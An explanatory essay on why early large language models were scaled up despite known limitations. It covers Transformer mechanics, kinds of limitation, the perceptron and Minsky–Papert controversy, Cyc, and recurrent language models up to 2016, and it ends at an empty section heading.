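# Why early large language models were scaled up despite known architectural limitations, and what that shows about research bets

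## How neural language models work and what counts as an architectural limitation

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It uses a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with adjustable numbers. Between about 2016 and 2022, a few research groups, including OpenAI and Google, spent fast-growing sums on ever larger networks of this kind. They settled on the Transformer, a design that a team at Google published in 2017. It is still the core of essentially all large language models in use, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

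The developers of these models knew about many of their flaws. GPT-3 had ten times as many adjustable numbers as any comparable predecessor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented it, has a section on its limitations and says that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits". OpenAI then trained GPT-4 with far more computation. The study of such flaws also became a branch of research outside the companies. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang et al., 2025) found that by 2025 more than 30% of papers on large language models dealt with their limitations.

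Early large language models were scaled up despite known limitations partly because the word "limitation" was used loosely. It covered faults in the architecture, but also in the training data and training objective, which developers could change while keeping the architecture.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts the next word in a text. In the sentence "The boots that the plumber left beside the boiler are muddy", a model given the words up to "boiler" assigns a probability to every possible next word. A good model gives high probability to "are" or "were", little to "is", and almost none to "giraffe". The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Training adjusts the network slightly to make "are" more probable in similar contexts, then repeats the process for the next word. To write new text, the program picks a likely next word, adds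 it to the end and predicts again.

The units are tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For simplicity, each word of the boots sentence counts as one token here.

Researchers measure the quality of the predictions by the loss. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take the negative logarithm of it. If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.05 it is 3.0; at certainty it is zero. The loss is the average penalty over all N tokens of a text:

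L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before i)

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, or weights, to reduce its loss, a measure of its prediction error. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Bowman (2023) writes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that the designs of OpenAI's first three GPT models "hardly differ at all", although GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much training compute as the first. Researchers could justify such increases because loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, along curves they fit with formulas called scaling laws.

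A network's architecture is the fixed pattern of which calculations feed into which. It is separate from the network's size, training data and training objective, which is to predict the next token.

### Two ways to read a sentence

Before 2017 the usual design for language was the recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps a single list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current token. To predict "are" after "The boots that the plumber left beside the boiler", it must retain the fact that "boots" is plural through seven more updates, each of which rewrites the same fixed-size memory. This is manageable over nine words, but over a novel, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, the network has to compress or overwrite the early chapters to make room for the later ones.

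Recurrence also prevents a computer from processing the tokens of one text in parallel, however many processors it has, because each step needs the result of the one before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, identified this as the main constraint to remove.

A Transformer has no running memory of that sort. It turns every token into a list of numbers (a vector) and adds information about the token's position, because the rest of the calculation would otherwise ignore word order. In the next step, called attention, the network computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "boiler", it multiplies that position's query with the key of every token so far to get a score for each, then scales the scores and converts them into weights that add up to one. The new vector for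 the position is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If training has gone well, "boots" can get a large weight here, so the information that it is plural reaches this position in one step, however far apart the two words are.

A Transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, then passes each position's result separately through a small neural network. GPT-3 stacks 96 of these layers. In a model that generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, since otherwise the model would have access to the token it has to predict. During training, the hardware can compute all positions in a layer at once, but the trained model still generates text one token at a time.

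Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer by how their costs grow, with n for the number of tokens and d for the length of each vector:

| Layer | Operations | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Attention | n² · d | constant | constant |

The n² arises because every token can look at every other. A text of 1,000 tokens has one million pairs to score, and a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 million. Making the text ten times longer therefore multiplies the pairs by a hundred, while a recurrent layer's work grows only tenfold. Preventing tokens from looking ahead removes about half the pairs at either length, so the ratio barely changes. Because of this growth, practical systems set a maximum text length in advance, called the context window, and discard whatever falls outside it, as *Fast weight programming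 and linear transformers* (2025) explains. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens.

At that length, the quadratic growth in operations was less of a burden than it looks. Vaswani and colleagues noted that an attention layer needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer whenever n is smaller than d, as it usually was for the sentences they translated. This was still true of GPT-3, whose vectors had 12,288 numbers. By the formulas above, a full attention layer of that size needs about a sixth as many operations as a recurrent layer. Quadratic growth was the flaw that critics could state most exactly, but it mainly limited the use of much longer texts, so OpenAI could postpone dealing with it.

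### Five kinds of limitation

People who call a language model limited may mean that no setting of its weights could do the task, that training fails to find the right setting, that the model needs too much computation, that the training objective does not reward the desired behaviour, or that the training data lack the needed information.

Mathematicians can prove that a network cannot compute certain functions, whatever its weights. For example, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per stored number cannot decide in a single pass, for strings of every length, whether ones outnumber zeros. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can imitate any such Transformer, and a classic theorem shows that circuits of this type cannot compute a majority at reasonable size. But the proof concerns strings of unlimited length, and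 the limit disappears if the number of bits grows even slowly with the length of the text. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small Transformers on this task, and the models learned to handle strings longer than any in their training. An impossibility proof can therefore be correct and still have little bearing on the lengths that users care about. Many one-pass limits also disappear when a model writes out intermediate steps.

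Training may also miss a solution that exists. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two models with the same two-layer architecture to multiply four-digit numbers. The first, trained only on questions and answers, stayed below 1% accuracy. For the second, they started with examples that included the working, then removed it bit by bit until only the question and answer remained. This model reached 100%, so the architecture can do the task, but ordinary training does not find the weights for it. Bai and colleagues traced the failure to the middle digits of the product, which depend on many pairs of input digits at once. The ordinary model learned the digits at either end and then stopped improving, and a twelve-layer model stopped at the same point. Size may still matter, since a two-billion-parameter model in earlier work they cite levelled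 off at 95%.

Even here, the cause is open to dispute. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single row. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This solution changes the network as well as the notation, so the Transformer's trouble with digits in a row remains.

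Parity, the question of whether a string holds an even number of ones, is the standard case in the theoretical literature. Changing any one digit changes the answer. A Transformer with the right weights can compute parity, but Transformers fail to learn it. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that for long enough strings the weights for functions like this fill a region of zero volume among all possible weights, so a random starting point almost surely misses it. Altabaa and colleagues found that their Transformers could not fit even the training examples. Several theories had predicted the failure, but they attributed it, apparently wrongly, to a Transformer being unable to express the function.

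A model may be able to do a task, and may have learned it, but still be too expensive to use. Full attention over very long texts is an example. Its computing time grows with the square of the text's length, and the straightforward program also stores a score for every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows the same way. The memory growth comes from the implementation, although it can look like a limitation of the architecture. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) presents a method that computes exactly the same function in far less memory, though its computing time still grows with the square of the length.

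The training objective has limitations too. It averages the loss over all tokens, so every token counts the same. In "The patient received 5 milligrams of the drug", a poor guess at "of" adds as much to the loss as an equally poor guess at "5", though only the wrong dose could harm anyone. Brown and colleagues listed the objective's failure to distinguish more important predictions from less important ones among GPT-3's flaws.

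Finally, the training data may not contain what the model needs. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman adapted a test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. In the usual version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the change. Keller and Eisenmann, who review the dispute, point to later work that removed many of the errors by spelling out what transparency implies. They suggest that a model trained only on text has trouble with a fact that people learn by looking. If they are right, the same architecture could do better if it were also trained on pictures.

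A limitation can be architectural only if it concerns what a model can express, what it can learn, or how much computation it needs, and a failure to learn is only partly due to the architecture. Bai and colleagues also got their small model to multiply without changing its architecture, by adding a second training target, the running sum of the digit products. Altabaa and colleagues found that large pretrained models behave differently from small Transformers trained from scratch on a single task, which suggests that data and training methods also shape what a given architecture can do.

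Critics and builders often had different kinds of limitation in mind. In a survey of language researchers from spring 2022, which Bowman cites, 51% agreed that some important problems would require expert-designed structure, such as grammar or symbolic rules. That is largely a criticism of how the network is built. Brown and colleagues saw a more fundamental limit in the training objective, and they proposed learning the objective from human judgements, training further with rewards, and adding images as input. All three are compatible with a Transformer, and developers have since adopted them widely. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the core architecture has changed less than the scale, the data and the training that adapts models to their users.

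### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it "as if it were true", for instance when relying on it to decide whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer. To pursue a theory is to spend effort on developing it, and scientists often pursue theories that are at present less believable than their rivals. A researcher could doubt that prediction alone would ever be enough and still have good reason to train the next model. Duerr and Fischer (2025) argue in *Rationally warranted promise* that pursuit usually demands less evidence than acceptance. Laudan held that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*,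 using cognitive science as her test case. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer (2025) objects that Laudan left unclear how to measure the rate or how to weigh one unsolved problem against another. Language modelling researchers partly avoided this difficulty because they could track the loss from one model to the next, though Bowman warns that a lower loss does not reveal which particular skills a model will have.

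## Two earlier bets: the perceptron and Cyc

Two older bets on machine intelligence had no comparable measure. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began building neural networks that learned from examples. By about 1966 the other main American groups had given up, largely because nobody could train networks with more than one adjustable layer. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, and his team kept adding to it for decades.

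### How the perceptron worked

Rosenblatt's network, the perceptron, sorted simple images into classes. His Mark 1 machine had 400 inputs in a 20-by-20 grid (the "retina"), 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 points of the retina. Only the connections from the association units to the output units had adjustable weights. Each output unit added up its weighted signals and switched on if the total passed a threshold.

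After a wrong answer, the perceptron's training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights solves a task, this procedure finds one in a finite number of steps. Transformers have a weaker guarantee, as their failure to learn parity shows.

The publicity went much further. The New York Times wrote of a future machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", as the AI publication Transformer recalls in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Rosenblatt was franker in his technical work. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the participants, reproduces part of a list of fifteen open problems from Rosenblatt's 1962 book. Rosenblatt was most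 pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising spatial relations. He also knew that his simplest machine treated two images as similar only if they covered nearly the same points, so it could not apply what it had learned about a square on the left to a square on the right.

### The XOR problem

The simplest task that defeats a single layer of adjustable weights is exclusive-or, or XOR: the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, the weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold θ. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5 it computes AND, because the total passes 1.5 only when both inputs are on. For XOR, the weights and the threshold would have to meet four conditions:

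| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is zero or more, so 2θ is at least θ. Therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights can meet all four conditions, however long the training runs.

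On a graph, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and the unit has to separate the corners where it outputs 1 from the rest with a straight line. XOR outputs 1 at two opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The share of yes-or-no functions that a single unit can compute falls sharply as inputs are added, from 14 of 16 with two inputs to 1,882 of 65,536, or under 3%, with four.

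Engineers knew this years before the famous critique. J. K. Hawkins used XOR as his example in a 1961 review, which Olazaran quotes, and described the remedy, an intermediate or "hidden" unit. For example, the hidden unit can compute AND, as above, and connect to the output unit with a weight of −2, while the direct weights stay at 1 and the output threshold is 0.5. One active input then gives a total of 1, which passes the threshold. Two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which does not.

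A person chose those weights, though. Hawkins wrote that networks with intermediate layers could produce any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train those layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked at MIT on the symbolic approach to AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Minsky, who had gone to the same high school as Rosenblatt, argued with him publicly at conferences. In the early 1960s Minsky and Papert set out to prove mathematically what perceptrons could not do, and in 1969 they published the results in a book, *Perceptrons*.

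Rosenblatt's perceptron could compute XOR, although people often sum up the book as a proof that perceptrons cannot. His machine had association units in front of its adjustable weights, and one such unit connected to both inputs can do the job of the hidden unit above. If association units may connect to the whole retina, a perceptron can compute anything. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted the class to perceptrons whose association units each connect to a small part of the retina. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory", they wrote. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of retina points connected to any one of its association units.

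Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from every point on the retina. To tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, a perceptron needs units whose number of input points grows without limit as the retina grows. On a 100 by 100 grid, units need input from many hundreds of points each.

They also considered units that each see only a small circle of the retina, and here the proof is XOR again on a larger scale. Take a figure so long that no unit sees both ends, and alter it only at the ends. Unaltered, it is in two pieces. A change at the left end alone joins them, and so does a change at the right end alone, but both changes together leave two pieces again. Let the units near the left end contribute L to the total before the change and L′ after it, let the units near the right end contribute R and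 R′, and let all the others contribute a fixed amount M. If the output is 1 whenever the total is above zero, a correct perceptron needs:

L + R + M ≤ 0
L′ + R + M > 0
L + R′ + M > 0
L′ + R′ + M ≤ 0

The two middle totals add up to the same sum as the first and last, so that sum would have to be both positive and not positive.

These theorems still hold for the networks they cover, which have one layer of adjustable weights and association units of limited reach. The book has no theorem that rules out training networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension" to such networks "is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

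They added that a short program on an ordinary computer can decide parity and connectedness with very little memory. Laudan, the philosopher who distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, held that a problem becomes an anomaly for a theory once a rival has solved it. By that standard, their point was a serious blow to the perceptron. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people also cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. This is a fair answer about parity but a weaker one about telling a figure from its background, which people do constantly and which Rosenblatt himself had listed as unsolved.

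Block also objected that Minsky and Papert treated the simple machine as the finished design, whereas perceptron researchers regarded it as a first step. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival neural network project at Stanford, made the same complaint. He considered the theorems irrelevant because his group was already working with more complicated networks, although it had not managed to train them.

### Whether the book ended the research

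Minsky took credit for the collapse, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those". Papert was less happy with the story. After neural networks had come back, he wrote in *One AI or Many?* that the standard history gave him a role in a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

Neural network research was already losing people and money before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Widrow's group had turned to adaptive antennas and filters by about 1965 or 1966. At about the same time, a third team, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money for its neural network, hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language of symbolic AI, and started building a robot. Rosenblatt carried on with little money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, gave grants of about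 $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

The critics may still be partly responsible, because their arguments could have done damage years before 1969. Minsky had published his main objections in 1961, repeated them in debates, and worked as a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute team. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and said that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money going into what they saw as misleading applications.

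Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the verdict that neural networks had no future to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. In his account, researchers at the time could reasonably read the technical results in several ways, and this reading became official because the symbolic side had won. He gives strong evidence that the theorems did not justify the verdict. The rest is harder to assess because he belongs to a school of sociology that refuses in advance to explain the end of a controversy by the winner's technical superiority. His interviews also suggest a simpler cause, which is that researchers could not get networks with several layers to train. Widrow said his group had "tried, and tried, and tried" to do so and that he stopped working on neural networks for lack of success.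 Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford Research Institute team, called the same problem the most critical one. The field was already stuck when *Perceptrons* came out, and the book helped turn an unsolved problem into a general verdict.

### How back-propagation removed the limit

An output unit's error is easy to calculate because the trainer knows the right answer, but hidden units have no given right answers. Rosenblatt had suggested in 1962 that errors could be sent backwards from the outputs, and he used the phrase "back-propagating", but he had no theory of how well this would work. Another obstacle was the threshold, which made each unit either on or off. A tiny change in a weight usually does not change such a unit's output, so the training procedure has no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower the weight.

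In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. The output o of each unit then varies gradually between 0 and 1, and calculus gives the effect of every weight on the final error. Each unit gets an error signal δ, which for a target output t is:

Output unit: δ = o(1 − o)(t − o)
Hidden unit: δ = o(1 − o) · Σ (δ of each unit it feeds × the weight of that connection)

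The network first computes its answer from input to output, then computes the δ values from output back to input. Each weight changes in proportion to both the δ of the unit it leads to and the signal it carried. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, and the method extends to any number of layers. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks with hidden units on a range of tasks and wrote that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge.

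Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, took a version of backpropagation to Minsky in about 1970 or 1971. By his account, Minsky was dismissive. Minsky remembered the idea and told Olazaran that he had thought it impractical, because it needed something like 100,000 repetitions, computers were perhaps too slow and expensive, and such procedures tended to settle on poor solutions. Papert pointed out in 1988 that the celebrated demonstrations of the 1980s were so small that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. Both may be right, because the hardware of 1970 could have handled those demonstrations but not the large applications that came later.

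Back-propagation lacks the perceptron's guarantee of success. Minsky and Papert stressed this in 1988 and warned that the method was a kind of hill-climbing, which tends to break down as problems get larger. They were mostly wrong about size, since developers now use back-propagation to train language models with hundreds of billions of weights, but their worry still holds for parity.

### Cyc

Lenat was already well known for AM and Eurisko, programs that searched for new ideas by following rules of thumb. AM rediscovered prime numbers but stopped finding interesting things once it had used up the rules he had given it. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was "hitting the same brick wall" because its programs lacked common sense, and this led to his bet on Cyc.

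His remedy was to have people write the common sense down. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that nobody eats while asleep, that a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He argued that such facts rarely appear in textbooks or even children's encyclopedias because writers assume everyone knows them. Staff entered them as statements in formal logic, and an inference program combined them. For instance, from the rule about eating and the fact that Ana is eating lunch, such a system can conclude that Ana is awake.

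Hand entry was supposed to be temporary. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) describes Lenat's prediction that once the knowledge base was large enough, Cyc would learn by reading ordinary texts and running its own experiments. Lenat started the project with several dozen researchers at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and it became a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The knowledge base reached about a million assertions in 1994 and about 24.5 million in 2017. In *Cyc*, an essay on the project's history, Liu puts the totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Counts of "rules" and "assertions" may not cover the same things in every year, but the labour matched the upper end of Lenat's estimate and the knowledge base grew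 to many times the size he had thought necessary. The system still did not begin to teach itself in the way he had predicted.

Cyc did find users. In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that turned to it for tasks such as detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. The known commercial applications used methods that were already standard in databases and expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and says the company's secrecy made matters worse.

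Opinions of Cyc differ mainly over its goal. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", according to the WIRED profile *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote an admiring obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*. In it, Marcus does not expect anyone to use Cyc in place of a language model, but he argues that machines still need to represent common sense and reason about it. In one of Lenat's last papers, he and Marcus proposed that developers of language models could learn from Cyc.

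Language models have undermined the premise of the bet. Few texts state that people must be awake to eat, as Lenat said, but many describe people waking up and then having breakfast, and a program trained to predict the next word can learn the pattern from them. Knowledge learned this way has gaps, as with GPT-3.5 and the transparent bag of popcorn, but it covers a wide range of everyday facts that nobody entered by hand.

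### The evidence at the time

By 1966 perceptron researchers had a proof that a single layer can learn whatever it can compute, several exact examples of what it cannot compute, and hand-made networks with hidden units that overcame the limit. They lacked a way to train such networks, and a bigger single-layer machine would not have provided one. Minsky and Papert also reported that existing machines got worse very quickly as tasks became harder. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding at the naval office, thought that a large machine would have been pointless.

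Sponsors therefore had good reason to refuse to pay for scale. They had much less reason to abandon the search for a training method, which cost little and whose success would have been easy to recognise. This is easier to see in hindsight, because researchers have dropped many approaches over problems that were never solved, and historians write less about those cases.

Everyone could follow the number of assertions in Cyc, but it measured how much the staff had entered and showed little about how well the system handled questions nobody had prepared it for. Lenat's team could have set aside a few thousand everyday questions and tested Cyc on them at one, two and four million assertions. A rising score would have supported his forecast, and a flat one would have counted against it long before the total reached 30 million. But Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, and its developers wrote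 mostly about ways of entering knowledge. The 1986 forecast included a number, but the team kept going after the knowledge base passed it without the expected change.

Cyc's customers did not provide a test either, because they were paying for services that were useful whether or not Cyc ever learned by itself. By contrast, researchers can measure a language model's loss on text it has never seen and compare the results at each size.

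## Recurrent language models, 2010 to 2017

Researchers were measuring loss on unseen text well before neural networks were good at language. The standard program then was the n-gram model, essentially a large table of counts. To predict the next word, a 5-gram model takes the last four words and looks up how often each possible fifth word followed them in the training text. If those four words never occurred together, it uses the last three, or fewer. The model cannot use anything earlier than the last four words. In the sentence about the plumber's boots, it would have to choose between "is" and "are" using only "left beside the boiler", words that suggest the wrong verb.

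Papers from this period usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Halving the perplexity lowers the loss by 0.69.

### How recurrent networks overtook word counts

Researchers knew that n-gram models used only a few words of context. Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, wrote that these models had remained basically the state of the art "despite known weaknesses". One reason was Joshua Goodman's 2001 observation that the advantage of some more sophisticated methods tended to shrink as the training data grew. Some researchers concluded that it was enough to collect as much text as possible and count word sequences. This was an early argument for scale, applied to the simplest design available. Mikolov replied that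 nobody could ever build a database of all possible sentences.

His own alternative was a small recurrent network. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, trained a 5-gram model on growing amounts of newspaper text and then averaged its predictions with those of a network trained on the same text:

| Training words | Perplexity, 5-gram alone | Perplexity with the network | Reduction |
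|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 336 | 271 | 19% |
| 1 million | 287 | 225 | 22% |
| 6.4 million | 221 | 156 | 29% |

Here the advantage grew with the amount of training data, although the last row also used a larger network (250 hidden units instead of 90). A mixture of several networks lowered the perplexity to 112. The most complex networks took several weeks to train, so the team used only 6.4 million of the 37 million words they had.

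Three years later, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, released a public test with about 0.8 billion words of news text and a vocabulary of 793,471 words. Their best 5-gram model reached a perplexity of 67.6 after three hours on 100 processors. Recurrent networks combined with n-gram features reached 58.3 with 256 hidden units, 54.5 with 512 and 51.3 with 1,024. The largest took ten days to train on 24 processors.

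### Fading gradients

By then researchers had known for nearly two decades why recurrent networks were hard to train. Back-propagation treats a recurrent network as a very deep one, with one layer for each word it has read, and sends the error back through every layer, multiplying it by the same recurrent weights each time. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden unit and a single weight w, where the state after t steps is the starting state times wᵗ. After 50 steps, a change in the first word has 0.5% of its original effect if w is 0.9, and 117 times its original effect if w is 1.1.

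The same thing happens in a full network, where the weights form a matrix. Pascanu and colleagues proved that with S-shaped units, whose slope is at most a quarter, the training signal from distant words shrinks exponentially whenever the matrix's largest eigenvalue (roughly, how much it stretches a vector when applied repeatedly) is below 4. Such a network could store a fact from 50 words back, but training rarely teaches it to, because the weights receive almost no signal that the fact mattered.

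A crude remedy for exploding signals is to scale down the total adjustment whenever it exceeds a set size. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the LSTM in 1997 to deal with fading signals. It adds a second store of numbers, the cell, which changes mainly by addition. Learned "gates" with values between 0 and 1 control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. If the gate for old content stays close to 1, the signal is multiplied by something close to 1 at every step and does not fade. Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, got similar results with a much simpler design that kept part of the recurrent weight matrix close to one that copies its input.

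### A sentence squeezed into one vector

The LSTM still had a memory of fixed size, which was a limitation in translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one LSTM to read an English sentence and a second to write the French. The second received only the final state of the first, so 8,000 numbers had to represent the whole sentence, regardless of its length.

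The design worked surprisingly well. Five of these networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A conventional system that assembled translations from counted phrases scored 33.3, and the best system of any kind scored 37.0. Each network had 384 million parameters and took about ten days to train.

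Much of the success came from feeding in the English words in reverse order, which Sutskever and colleagues found raised the score of a single network from 26.2 to 30.6. Reversing the words doesn't change the average distance between an English word and its French counterpart, but it puts the first English words immediately before the first French ones. The researchers had no complete explanation, but suspected that these few short links helped back-propagation get started.

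Recurrence also made training hard to run on parallel hardware. One graphics processor (GPU) handled 1,700 words a second, which was too slow. The team could not divide a sentence among several GPUs, so they put each of the four layers on its own GPU and split the computation that chose each output word among four more. The eight GPUs processed 6,300 words a second, 3.7 times the speed of one.

### Attention as a repair

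Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. They kept the recurrent networks and changed the connection between them. Two recurrent networks read the source sentence, one in each direction, and the system stores their states for every word instead of only the last. Before writing each output word, a small network scores every source word against the current state of the writing network. As in the Transformer, the scores become weights for a sum, here of the stored states:

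weight of source word j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of every source word)

Suppose the writing network is translating "European Economic Area" and the scores of the three words are 0, 0 and 2. Their weights are then about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the sum consists mostly of "Area" and the network can begin with "zone". In the trained model, the largest weights fell on "Area" first and then moved back one word at a time as the network wrote "zone économique européenne".

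The researchers trained models with and without attention on the same data by the same procedure. When the training sentences were up to 50 words long, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8. A model with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the model without attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Without attention, quality fell steeply as sentences got longer, while with attention it did not decline even at 50 words or more.

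Sutskever and colleagues had reported no trouble with long sentences, so the bottleneck may have depended on the vector's size. Their vector was much larger than the one in Bahdanau and colleagues' comparison model, which had 1,000 hidden units, and they had also reversed the input. A larger vector can be enough for sentences, but it would have to keep growing for paragraphs and books, whereas attention stores more states as the text gets longer. According to *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015), several groups had found attention crucial for models of this type.

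### Enlarging the LSTM

Plain language modelling went on without attention, and there researchers simply built bigger LSTMs. At Google, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained a series of them on the One Billion Word Benchmark:

| LSTM | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 512 units | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| One layer, 1,024 units | 0.82 | 48.2 |
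| One layer, 2,048 units | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| One layer, 8,192 units | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| Two layers, 8,192 units each | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| The same, reading words letter by letter | 1.04 | 30.0 |

The parameter counts are misleading because most of the parameters are in the tables that hold a vector for each of the 793,471 words. In the best model, 0.82 of the 1.04 billion were in the output table. The size of the model's memory mattered far more, and the best models were the largest that fitted on a GPU. Size alone was not enough, though. The one-layer model with 8,192 units reached a perplexity of only 37.9 until the team added strong dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training to prevent it from memorising.

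The previous record perplexity for a single model was 51.3, where lower is better. A smaller LSTM beat it after two hours of training on 32 GPUs, while the best one took three weeks. An average of ten LSTMs reached 26.1, and adding an improved n-gram model lowered this to 23.7, against an earlier record of 41.0. The mixture could also write fairly fluent news sentences, with errors such as companies facing "ever-changing and ever-changing environmental challenges".

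Dario Amodei, who later worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and now runs the AI company Anthropic, had a similar experience with speech. He recalled it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Amodei said his views on scaling began to form in 2014, when he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu to build the best speech recognition system he could, with plenty of data and GPUs. He added layers to a recurrent network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and he "just saw these very consistent patterns". At first he assumed that this was peculiar to speech. He thinks the assignment helped, since a young academic would have had to come up with something new. Amodei gave no figures, and by 2023 he was running a company built on scaling, so his account is better evidence of what persuaded him than of how well the networks scaled.

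### What size did not fix

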